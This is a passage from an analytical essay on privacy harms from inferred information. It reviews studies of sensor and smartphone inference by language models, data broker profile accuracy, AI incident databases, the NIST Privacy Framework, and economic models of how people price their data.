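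Checking beliefs exactly is intractable in general, but Guarnieri and colleagues found a restricted class of models for which it is fast. In tests with up to 100,000 invented patients, each check took less than 0.3 seconds, after at most two and a half minutes of preparation. The restriction is significant because it rules out family trees with loops, and two children with the same parents form a loop. Angerona would still protect such a family's secrets, but its checks would not be guaranteed to be fast.

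### Channels that nobody wrote down

All these methods need either a list of rules or a database small enough to search for them. In most current systems, nobody has written the rules down, and a model may learn patterns that its designers never considered. *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (Paul, Bovero and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal that seems to reveal almost nothing. A wearable sensor reports only whether the wearer is moving and does not transmit its detailed readings.

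Eleven people wore sensors on their wrists and ankles and in a front pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. A random guess among these seven activities is right about 14% of the time. When the researchers shuffled short stretches of the sensors' yes-or-no signal, a model identified the activity about 30% to 35% of the time. With the stretches in their original order, accuracy rose to about 56%, though the paper's abstract gives about 65%. The order helps to identify the activity because walking produces a regular rhythm of movement, while sitting produces long periods of stillness. Removing the wearers' body measurements or the position of the sensor made little difference to accuracy.

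Paul and colleagues describe the lower figure as a ceiling set by the information in the signal. The ceiling applies only when stretches of the signal are analyzed separately, so a model that sees them in order can exceed it. A company that tested single readings and found them safe could be badly wrong about the safety of a full day of readings.

Giving the model the raw motion readings as well raised accuracy to between 70% and 99%, but what it learned from them carried over less well to other devices and parts of the body. A test on one device may therefore be a poor guide to another. The privacy loss is also smaller than a comparison with random guessing suggests, because most people sit far more than they jog, so in daily life an observer could often guess correctly without any signal. Paul and colleagues say that the risk depends on what the device releases, what else the attacker can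 see, which fact the attacker wants and how capable the attacker is, and they make no general claim about sensors.

Their method can find a channel without anyone writing a rule first, but someone still has to choose what to look for. The researchers looked for activities, and they knew which ones people were performing because they had asked for them. The same experiment could not show whether the signal also indicates depression or pregnancy.

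### A checklist tested on four real incidents

Most organisations will never run an experiment like this and are more likely to follow a checklist. The standards agency NIST publishes a Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to managing privacy risks. Only one of its 100 detailed goals mentions inference, and NIST links that goal to nine recommended safeguards. In *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, Landis and Kroll asked whether those nine would have helped in four incidents that predated the framework. The last column counts the safeguards they judged relevant.

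| Incident | What became public | What others could infer | Relevant safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdX, 2014 | Anonymised records of students on online courses | Which student a record described | 8 of 9 |
| New York taxis, 2013 data | Journeys, with drivers' licence numbers scrambled | Drivers' identities and some passengers' movements | 8 of 9 |
| Strava, 2018 | A world map of popular exercise routes | The locations of military bases and a covert CIA site | 4 of 9 |
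| "Pizza Index", 1998 | A franchise owner's account of pizza orders in Washington | When government offices were unusually busy | 4 of 9 |

The safeguards mostly concern identifying people in anonymised data, so they fit the first two incidents best. Landis and Kroll thought that differential privacy, applied well, would have protected the EdX and taxi records, but they also cited research that found it insufficient when taxi trips are treated as continuous routes.

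It would not have helped with Strava, a fitness app that had already combined its users' routes so that its map identified nobody. But bright exercise tracks in the Afghan wilderness could hardly belong to anyone except foreign soldiers. The pizza orders also revealed nothing about individual customers, and the records belonged to a business that the Pentagon did not control.

Landis and Kroll found useful safeguards in NIST's wider catalogue that the framework does not link to inference. These include human review before data leave the organisation and "operations security", the military practice of asking what an adversary could infer from ordinary activity. They also recommend training staff to recognise inferences. One of the nine safeguards includes an optional motivated intruder test, but they found no sign that anyone had run one in these cases.

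The analysis reveals a gap in the checklist, but it cannot show how often the checklist fails. Landis and Kroll chose four incidents that were already known and judged them in hindsight from public documents. Such a sample would not include an organisation that spotted a channel in time and quietly closed it.

NIST issued a draft update of the framework in April 2025, and NIST (2026) said the final version would follow that year. It was still a draft on 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026). JD Supra's *Privacy Framework 1.1 Gets a Tune-Up in NIST's Latest Draft Update* (2025) describes a new section on AI that covers attacks on people's data, such as reconstructing records or finding out whether someone's record was used in training. Neither attack resembles Maria's case, where the shop didn't extract anyone's record.

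### What can be found, and when

Before release, an organisation can find exact rules within its own tables, and it can test for a statistical pattern if it knows the true answers for enough people. Those answers are often hard to get. The shop cannot measure how well purchases reveal a medical condition unless it has some customers' diagnoses. Marks made a similar point about databases, which can control an inference only if they contain both the data it starts from and the fact inferred. Collecting fewer sensitive facts is usually good for privacy, but it also makes an organisation less able to test for these patterns. The shop could ask volunteers for their diagnoses, though it would then have to protect those too.

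Other channels appear only after release, because they depend on what others publish or notice. Observers took only days to find the bases on Strava's map. An organisation can sometimes trace such a leak by checking its query records or planting known facts, but by then it may be too late to withdraw the data.

Reviewers may never find some channels. Mallory and her neighbour may be the only people who know about their conversation, and an insurer has no reason to announce which pattern it uses. Models also find links that a reviewer would be unlikely to list, such as the one between liking curly fries and having a high IQ. A negative result can also go out of date, as Al Ameen's did when one more program answered questions that the others had all failed to answer.

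An organisation can therefore prove that a channel exists, but it generally can't prove that there are none. Differential privacy is a partial exception. Its guarantee doesn't require a search for channels, but it doesn't cover general patterns such as the one that exposed Maria.

### What an inventory of channels would contain

An inventory would start with the information that leaves the organisation, because the same database can produce both a harmless total and a revealing sequence. Each entry would cover one output and one protected fact. The table shows an invented entry for the shop, using the figures from the earlier example.

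| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What leaves, and who receives it | Each cardholder's purchases, sent weekly to an advertising firm |
| Level of detail | Product names and dates, in order |
| Protected fact | The medical condition |
| Baseline and result | A flag raises the probability from 2% to 17% |
| Result with outside knowledge | From 20% to 71% if the recipient knows the customer's age |
| Evidence | Purchases and diagnoses from volunteers |
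| Not tested | Recipients who also hold data from other shops |
| Decision, and who made it | Send broad product categories instead, and repeat the test; head of data |
| When to test again | After a year, or sooner if the recipient gains new data or a much better model appears |

The row for what the shop did not test matters because a reader could otherwise assume that anything unlisted is safe. If the shop draws the inference itself, the entry should also give the purpose of the inference and how often it is right. Landis and Kroll suggest including both in public privacy policies. The shop could also use these entries in any risk assessment the law requires.

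The shop could not test everything, because 20 outputs, 15 protected facts and three assumptions about outside knowledge would require 900 tests. It would do better to start with the facts that somebody could use to refuse a person something or charge them more, and with the recipients who could do so.

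## Inferences made from real people's data

The most direct way to check an inference about someone is to show it to them. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, did this with 465 American adults, using data from their phones. Their app, Priva-See, asked for access to photos, contacts, calendar and location, as popular social media apps often do. It sent the data it collected to language models, which made five inferences about each person. Participants rated each inference for accuracy and said how comfortable they were with it.

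### Five inferences from each phone

The app collected the phone's current location, up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and only ten photos. It favoured photos that seemed likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's open models from 2024 used this material to draft inferences about subjects such as health, politics and relationships. A final step selected the five drafts that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true.

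Participants rated 48.8% of the roughly 2,300 inferences as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 30.9% as inaccurate to some degree, including 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. They rated the rest as neither accurate nor inaccurate.

About a quarter of the inferences were about location, and 17% were about money. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5%, religion for 4.5%, mental health for 2.6% and sexual orientation for 1.4%. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on the drug Concerta, and the model correctly inferred that the participant had ADHD.

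Many inferences were about people who had never agreed to take part. Nearly a quarter were about "you or someone close to you", and roughly a tenth were about the participant's family or relationships. For example, a calendar entry about an ultrasound appointment revealed that one participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

### What the 48.8% measures

Some of these results required almost no inference. The models read a policy number off a photo of an insurance card, and concluded that someone with a calendar full of therapy sessions was having therapy. An app that collects such facts still causes a privacy loss, but its success reflects how much people record on their phones more than how much a model can infer. Radway and colleagues give a single accuracy figure that doesn't separate these results from those that required more inference.

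Other inferences relied on where a person lived. The models inferred that one participant was a Mormon because many Mormons lived nearby, and that another was probably Hispanic for a similar reason. Anyone who knew the address could have made those guesses, so the rest of the phone's data added little. Radway and colleagues could have measured this by also showing participants some inferences written for someone else of similar age from the same area. If people had rated 30% of those as accurate, much of the 48.8% would have come from guesses that fit many people.

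The phrase "you or someone close to you" also makes an inference more likely to be right. If a condition affects 2% of people and someone has ten close friends and relatives, the chance that at least one of the eleven has it is about 20%, assuming each person's risk is independent of the others'.

Staab and colleagues relied on a reader's judgement of what Reddit users had revealed. Self-rating has an advantage over this method because a phone's owner usually knows whether she has diabetes. However, she may deny an embarrassing truth or accept a vague statement that would fit almost anyone. The scale also ran from "accurate" to "extremely inaccurate", which may have made the top rating easier to choose than the bottom one.

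Radway and colleagues call their accuracy figures lower bounds, because a large company would have better models, more photos and far more computing power. Such a company would surely learn more about each person. Its accuracy rate could still be lower, though, because Priva-See showed participants only the five most promising drafts. An app that made 50 inferences about each person and got 40% of them right would have a worse rate than Priva-See but would reveal 20 facts instead of two or three.

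The sample probably left out some of the people with the most to hide. About half of the eligible people on the recruitment website did not take part, and those who did could give the app access to only some of their photos and contacts. Low earners were overrepresented, with 29% of participants earning less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of the US population. This may have lowered the accuracy figure, because a third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, such as assuming that someone in a rich area was rich.

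### Comfort and willingness to share

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak, at 0.26, and people who gave high ratings to everything may account for some of it. Many of the accurate inferences were also harmless, such as the industry someone worked in. When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was sensitive or private.

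Some participants worried about the practical consequences of errors. One person, whose income the models had overestimated, feared that the tax authorities or a burglar might make the same mistake. Another was happy for people to believe the overestimate.

After seeing the inferences, participants were less comfortable with the idea of giving a social media app access to their data. For someone with average ratings, the odds of giving a more comfortable answer fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for calendars, 52% for location and 40% for contacts.

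Radway and colleagues conclude that comfort fell most when the inferences were both accurate and uncomfortable, but their statistical model clearly supports only the effect of discomfort. For photos, the odds of comfort fell by 83% among people one standard deviation less comfortable than average with their inferences, and by 39% among those one standard deviation more comfortable. Accuracy made no clear difference for photos, calendars or location. The model does show a small effect of accuracy for contacts, but the margin of error is more than 50 times narrower than for the other three kinds of data. This looks like a calculation error, because the participants were the same.

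About half of the participants said they would change how they grant permissions, but Radway and colleagues did not check whether they did. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any inferences. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought they were expected to be concerned.

### How accurate commercial profiles are

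Radway and colleagues compare Priva-See's accuracy with that of major data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, which they say were right about age and gender only 24.4% of the time. That figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) and is not comparable with Priva-See's result.

In late 2016, Neumann and colleagues took web browsers that brokers had labelled as belonging to men aged 25 to 54 and matched them to members of a survey panel who had stated their own age and gender. On average, 24.4% of the labels were right. The same paper reports accuracy of 73% to 87% for labels such as "interested in travel". Neither result shows whether the brokers were more accurate than Priva-See, because the tasks differed. For the age and gender labels, the brokers had to get two facts right about a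 browser's unknown user, whereas Priva-See could select which inferences to present about a phone whose owner was holding it.

The brokers' results also come with baselines, which Priva-See's do not:

| Broker's label | Labels that were right | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Man | 42.3% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
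| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |

The ratio is the posterior divided by the prior. It was 8.5 for the flag in the shopping example. None of the brokers' labels reached 2, although the ratio cannot exceed 1.5 for an interest that 67% of people share.

Some of the baselines are rough. In most cases, Neumann and colleagues could check the first label only for men aged 25 to 44, who would make up about 18% of users by the table's figures, so the brokers may have done better than chance. The travel baseline is the share of Australians with a passport, and the fitness baseline is the share who exercise enough to benefit their health, so neither quite measures interest.

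Brokers also make more mistakes when people share a computer. Their labels for men were right 51% of the time in households without children and 37% in households with children. Advertising software that also chose where to place the ads did better. When six such platforms ran a campaign aimed at men aged 25 to 54, an average of 59% of the ads reached men in that age group.

*Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, published November 2026) audits a different source of error, the step that attaches a profile to a person. It uses data from 2019–20, when the companies LiveRamp and Kochava had linked American voter records to mobile devices, and compares the age and gender in each voter record with what the device's user said in a survey. Age and gender both agreed in 21.8% of LiveRamp's links and in 23.6% of the links that Kochava had labelled as matching an individual.

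Random links would agree about 10% of the time. Konitzer and Rothschild correct for this with the same formula that Francis uses for anonymity loss. For Kochava it gives

(0.236 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.15

so only about 15% of those links would lead to the right person. The figure for LiveRamp is 13%, though it rests on just 119 links. Apple has restricted tracking on its phones since then, so today's products may perform differently. But a test of whether a trait is correct can easily miss this kind of error. A company could correctly infer that a woman is pregnant and then send the advertisement to her father's phone.

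Errors are more common for some people than for others. Sapiezynski (2024) reports tests of 15 brokers in which better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) found in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* that one broker had the correct age for 64% of white adults and 51% of Hispanic adults in North Carolina. Businesses also use brokers to confirm identities and run background checks, as Kaplan and colleagues point out. Someone could lose a job because of a wrong match in a background check, whereas an advertiser who shows a banner to the wrong person loses less than half a cent at the prices Neumann and colleagues give.

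### Profiles held by the advertising platforms

Platforms such as Google know more about their users than a broker does, partly because users give them information directly. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared the age range in people's advertising settings with their real age. When people were logged in, the range Google used on its own services was right for 67% of them, wrong for 9% and missing for 24%. When they were logged out, the range it used on other websites was right for 11%, wrong for 11% and missing for the rest. Much of the 67% may be disclosed data rather than inference, because many account holders have given Google their date of birth.

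Sensitive interests, such as an illness or a religion, are harder to audit. EU law bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that an auditor must therefore check that a system does not infer such traits from ordinary data. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to select any sensitive category. Software could still learn to show advertisements for insulin pumps to people who behave as if they had diabetes. Outsiders have little to check such software against because, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the platforms do not publish estimates of how accurate their data are.

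### What incident records contain

Accuracy tests don't measure what happens when someone acts on an inference. Databases of AI incidents are an obvious place to look for this, because they collect reports of systems that caused harm or controversy. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 321 privacy incidents from one such database, the AIAAIC Repository. Of these, 310 came from the 364 cases tagged as privacy issues in the database. The other 11 came from a random sample of 69 untagged cases, a tenth of the total, which implies that the untagged cases they did not read contained about 100 more.

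Lee and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping types of risk. Surveillance appeared in 150 incidents, and inference appeared mainly in two smaller groups. In 49 incidents, a system combined data about people to infer something not recorded in the data. In 27, a system inferred people's character, emotions or other traits from their face or voice. Lee and colleagues call this group "phrenology/physiognomy", after the discredited sciences. It includes research models, such as one that sorted photographs by sexual orientation.

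The counts reflect what journalists noticed, so they are a poor guide to how common harmful inferences are. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. In more than half of the privacy incidents, the company had not told investors about that type of risk before or after the incident.

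The categories used to classify incidents also make the harm harder to measure. Allmendinger and colleagues used a list that appears in MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* and that puts leaking sensitive information and "correctly inferring" it under one heading. A count based on that list combines stolen medical records with inferred illnesses, and false inferences don't fit the heading.

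Even a database entry about a privacy harm may not mention a consequence. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) identifies 36 incidents in education and employment. It sorts 35 of them by type of harm, omitting one for lack of information, and labels 12 as privacy harms. It describes these 12 as systems that captured or misused people's biometric, audio or written data, a description that leaves out what happened to the students and jobseekers.

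### Cases with a consequence

Some of Lee and colleagues' examples come close to showing that someone was refused or charged more because of an inference. Health insurers and lenders chose low-risk customers using DeepScore, a system that judges from people's voices whether they are being deceptive. Some applicants were presumably refused or offered worse terms, but none are identified. A start-up scanned babysitters' social media posts to rate their risk of drug abuse or bullying, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether any babysitter lost a job as a result. In 2018, Argentina's government used a model to predict teenage pregnancy from names and addresses. A girl on its list might have received help, unwanted attention or nothing.

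The clearest case of exposure comes from Shenzhen in China, where a camera system detected jaywalkers, identified them and displayed their names and photographs on roadside screens. The consequence is easy to trace because the same system made the inference and published it. The inference also concerned something people had done in public, unlike an inference about a hidden illness. The best-documented false inferences are still TransUnion's terrorist labels, which people had a chance of finding because they appeared in credit reports.

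None of these examples includes reported violence, though some leaks would make it easier to find a victim. Radway and colleagues recount that in 2025 hackers stole terabytes of location data from the broker Gravy Analytics, which US regulators had already penalised for collecting and selling such data without consent. Location records can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. It is not clear from the theft whether anyone used the records to find a victim, and someone a stalker found this way might never learn how.

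Most people affected by an inference are like a rejected borrower who receives a letter but probably not the voice score that contributed to the rejection. If she never learns that the score exists, she can't report it to a journalist or a regulator, and no database will include her case.

If she did find out, she would still have to show that the score had changed the decision. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of applicants with low voice scores and 20% of everyone else. The score may have doubled the risk of refusal. It may also have made no difference, if low scorers tend to have low incomes and the lender refuses low and high scorers at the same rate at every level of income. The borrower cannot tell which is true from her own refusal, because only the lender has the other applicants' records.

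### What a study of consequences would need

To link inferences to outcomes, researchers would have to record each inference before anyone acted on it, find out whether it was true and trace everyone who received it. They would also need to know what would have happened without it. A lender could estimate this by running old applications through its software again without the inference, such as a score inferred from the applicant's voice. If the cut-off was 620 and an applicant scored 610 with the voice score but 640 without it, the voice score caused the software to refuse her. This method would not capture the effect on a loan officer who saw the voice score and distrusted the applicant because of it.

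A randomised trial could measure both effects. The lender would withhold the inference in half of all applications, chosen at random, and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 applicants in each group.

Outside researchers can run a limited version of this experiment with fake accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) reports on six TikTok accounts with different ages and interests, which were shown a total of 7,095 videos in ten days. For each account, the researchers measured the share of advertisements that matched its interest. They then subtracted the share matching that same interest among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference estimates the effect of the profile without access to TikTok's records. Fake accounts can reveal which advertisements a person would see,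 but not whether an inference would affect that person's mortgage application or job.

Priva-See shows why it would be difficult to follow real people instead. Radway and colleagues deleted each participant's data and the inferences once that person had finished. This protected the participants, but it also means that nobody can check in five years whether any of them lost a job because of a similar inference. Researchers would detect rare and serious harms only if they followed many thousands of people for years. They would have to keep a file of sensitive inferences about each person, and a leak of those files could cause the harm the study was meant to measure.

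## How people judge and price inferred information

Researchers can seldom trace the consequences of an inference, so many ask the people concerned instead. Some ask how people feel about an inference or what harm they expect from it. Others offer money for personal data and see who accepts.

### Inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*). Each participant uploaded their chat history to a tool that extracted facts from the messages and drew conclusions from those facts. If a user asked for help with a sick note, for example, the tool might conclude that she felt under pressure at work.

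The tool sorted its inferences into six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the remaining inference it scored as most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in all.

Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, even though the tool had picked half of the inferences because they were sensitive. Still, 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

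People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences they had not expected, with an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those they had expected. One woman did not dispute the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not realised that her chats could reveal it.

Participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inferences they considered wrong (22) but only 9% of the accurate ones (15). Among the errors, the tool had given one person somebody else's name and treated another's single request as a habit. The accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable were on subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research. People in the Priva-See study were also less comfortable with errors. Participants considered other inferences accurate but of no use to the system. One man who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for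 it to remember anything about his family.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Type of inference | AI company, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to choose advertisements | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

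Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising.

Participants wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences and to stop some accurate ones from being shared further. They also wanted temporary facts to expire, and some wanted to approve each transfer to an outside company. They relied on seeing the messages an inference was based on to make these decisions. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for every action could become a burden.

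The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they may differ from what ChatGPT stores or uses.

### A score for perceived harm

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan tried to measure harm by asking people what harms they expect. They asked 400 students to consider software that infers facts about people to predict who will drop out of a course or whom an employer should hire. For each of six kinds of data, including personality, emotional state and disability, the students rated how far they agreed that its use could lead to each of 14 harms, such as stereotyping, manipulation, harassment, stress and inaccurate decisions. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

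The answers to the 14 items were highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a scale rise and fall together, was between 0.93 and 0.96 in the education version, out of a maximum of 1. That implies an average correlation between items of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A single underlying factor explained 50% to 66% of the variation across both versions. Gajavalli and colleagues concluded that the 14 items measure one thing, privacy harm, and that their sum gives the "total privacy harm" of using a particular kind of data.

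The scale detected objections that a question about secrecy would miss. Students expected harm from software that used their motivation to predict whether they would drop out, although they mostly did not regard motivation as private. They expected much less harm when an employer used the same information. Women expected more harm than men from several kinds of data in the education version, but the hiring version showed no significant difference.

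The sum mostly measures how many kinds of harm a person expects, and is a poor measure of how bad any of them would be. A student who mildly agrees with all 14 statements scores 14. A student who strongly agrees that the software will lead to harassment, and strongly disagrees with everything else, scores −24, even though harassment may be worse than all of the first student's worries combined.

Consistency also does not prove that the items measure privacy harm. Four of them concern wrong inferences or inaccurate, inconsistent or unreliable decisions, so a student who simply distrusts software could score highly. The items need independent testing, as an older scale shows. In *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)*, Groß (2020) tested one of the most widely used measures of privacy concern on three separate samples and found weaknesses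 that raised doubts about how well it measured concern. A version with eight questions instead of ten worked better.

Even a perfect scale of this kind would measure only what people expect, not how often the harms happen. It would also miss people who are harmed without knowing it, like the borrower who never learns of her voice score.

### What people pay and what they demand

Harm measured in dollars is easier to compare with other losses than harm rated on a scale, but the price people put on privacy depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues offered gift cards to mall shoppers. A $10 card kept purchases anonymous, while a $12 card linked them to the holder's name. Of the people who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, turning down $2, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Only 9.7% of those who started with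 the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous. If each shopper had placed a fixed value on anonymity, the two shares should have been about the same.

Economists call the amount people demand to give something up their willingness to accept, and the amount they would spend to get it their willingness to pay. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's average willingness to accept was 5.47 times their willingness to pay. The typical ratio for other goods is 2.92.

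A gap of that size can greatly change an estimate of harm. Suppose 10,000 shoppers would pay an average of $1 each to keep their purchases anonymous. By that measure, the estimated loss from tracking them is $10,000. For the same data and uses, the estimate could be $54,700 if researchers instead asked how much the shoppers would demand to give up anonymity they already had.

Researchers can at least reward honest answers. In a common method, a participant names the lowest price she would accept for her data, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. She could therefore miss a price she would have accepted if she overstates her minimum, or have to sell for too little if she understates it.

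The range of random prices limits what this method can measure. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), the computer drew prices between $0 and $95, so a participant who wanted $500 had no financial reason to say $500 rather than $100. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) used a range of only $0.25 to $1 in an experiment on selling data from the social network X.

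Other researchers infer prices from choices between products. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions to an AI assistant, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. If a plan with human reviewers had to be $4 cheaper for people to choose it as often as one without them, avoiding the reviewers would be worth $4 to them. Price was the main reason for 38% of the selections. The calculation leaves out cases where people took neither plan, so it may underrepresent those who object most strongly.

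### A taste for privacy and a reason to hide

The price people put on their personal data can combine two kinds of preference. *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (2024) describes an intrinsic preference as a dislike of being observed even if nothing bad follows. An instrumental preference comes from what a person expects others to do with the information, and it can also make people want to share, for example when they expect a discount.

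Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated the two kinds of preference in an experiment with 2,583 Americans. Participants first answered questions about smartwatches and about themselves. Lin then asked whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch maker she had invented. Because she already had the answers, she knew what the people who refused were withholding.

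For some participants, each answer they shared added one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card, whatever the answer was. They had nothing to gain by hiding an unfavourable answer, so Lin attributed their refusals to intrinsic preference. For other participants, the reward was higher if they had a high income or planned to buy a digital device, and lower if not. Lin used the difference between the groups to measure the instrumental preference.

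Without a reward, 50% of people shared their gender and 29% shared information about their children. A reward averaging $0.33 per answer raised those figures to 70% and 53%. Lin estimated that the average intrinsic value ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about children.

The average for a full profile of nine answers was $10.34. A company that wanted 97.5% of people to share each answer would have to offer $29.72 per person. These figures may be too low for the whole population, because people who join survey panels may be more willing than others to share information.

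The value of the instrumental part depends on what a company concludes about people who say nothing. Suppose an insurer has three equally large groups of customers, who cost it $100, $200 and $600 per person a year, and it charges each customer their expected cost. If nobody reveals their group, everyone pays the average of $300, so each high-cost customer saves $300 by staying silent.

The low-cost customers can save $200 by revealing their group, so they do. The average cost of the silent customers rises to $400, which gives the middle group a reason to reveal their group too. Only the high-cost customers are now silent, so the insurer charges them $600 and they save nothing by staying silent.

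Intrinsic preferences can prevent this. If half of the low-cost and middle groups stay silent because they dislike being observed, the average cost of the silent customers is $375. A high-cost customer then saves $225 by staying silent, while a silent low-cost customer pays $275 more than if she disclosed her cost. A high-cost customer can therefore save $300, $225 or nothing by keeping the same fact secret, depending on what other people do.

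Lin found a similar mixture in her data. Richer participants had less financial reason to hide their income but a stronger intrinsic dislike of sharing it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. She then simulated a smartwatch seller that used the shared data to set personalized prices. The average price was $179 if the seller ignored customers' decisions to withhold data and $194 if it took them into account, close to the $199 it would have charged with complete data. But its profits barely improved, because it learned something about the customers who withheld data as a group and little about each one.

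Lin also concluded that participants given a plain explanation correctly understood, on average, how their answers would affect their reward. The evidence for this is weak. Moving up one income level actually added two percentage points to a person's chance of winning. She estimated that participants believed it added 2.1 points, but the uncertainty range was 0.1 to 4.0. The experiment also involved only one company with one stated purpose, which is much easier to understand than a chain of data brokers.

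### When one person's sale reveals another

In Lin's simulation, a company could profit by buying full profiles from a small sample of customers, learning which kinds of people would pay more, and applying the pattern to the rest. This would be worthwhile only if a sample of about 7% or less were enough to reveal the pattern.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens to prices when one person's data reveal something about another. The following example adds numbers to the paper's central two-user case. Ana and Beth are sisters, and each one's data reveal 90% of what there is to know about the other. A platform would earn $100 from knowing everything about either sister. Losing all her privacy would cost Ana $50 and Beth $300, and a partial loss would cost them proportionately less.

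If Beth were the only user, the platform would not buy her data, because she would want $300 for data worth $100 to it. When both sisters are users, each one's sale reveals only the 10% about her that the other's data have not already revealed. Ana will therefore accept $5 (10% of $50), and Beth will accept $30 (10% of $300). The platform pays $35 for information worth $200 to it, while the sisters lose privacy they value at $350.

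In general, the price of a person's data is

price = value of her full privacy × (share known if she sells − share known anyway)

The table shows how the outcome changes with the similarity between the sisters. In each row, the platform makes the most profitable offer.

| Share that each sister's data reveal about the other | Who sells | Ana receives | Beth receives | Beth's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
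| 0% | Ana | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | Ana | $50 | $0 | $150 |
| 90% | Both | $5 | $30 | $300 |
| 99% | Both | $0.50 | $3 | $300 |

In the last row, measuring Beth's loss by the market price would give $3, a hundredth of the real amount. In the second row, Beth's data has no price because she sold nothing, but she still loses $150.

The lowest prices depend on each sister expecting the other to sell. If Ana expected Beth to refuse, she would accept no less than $50. In the 90% case, the platform would then do best to buy only Ana's data, and Beth would lose $270 and receive nothing.

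Prices fall less sharply in the full model of Acemoglu and colleagues, because even a person's own data are an imperfect guide to them. If two people are identical in the relevant trait, and half of the variation in their data is random noise, each would still receive a third of what a single seller would. But weak correlations can matter when there are more people. One example has two groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group. People in the first group value their privacy at slightly less than the platform would earn from their data. If those in the second group value theirs at five times what the platform would earn, a correlation of 0.08 between members of different groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

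In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) reached a similar result for a broker that sells customers' data to a company, which uses the data to set prices. The broker has to pay each customer only for what her data add to everyone else's. Suppose customers know their own tastes exactly, and other people's data already explain 99% of the variation in what one customer would pay for the product. Her payment covers only 1% of her loss. The gap widens as the number of customers grows.

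In their model, data about other people can also do good. Other people's experiences can help customers decide whether they will like a new product, and this may be worth more to them than they lose through higher prices. When customers are similar, the broker may earn more by removing their names, so that the company learns about overall demand but can't set a personal price for each customer. A low price for data therefore doesn't prove that people lost out, since it may only reflect how little one person's data add to the rest.

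### Whether prices and ratings can stand in for harm

In these models, people know how much their own data and other people's data reveal, but real users often don't. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from their writing.

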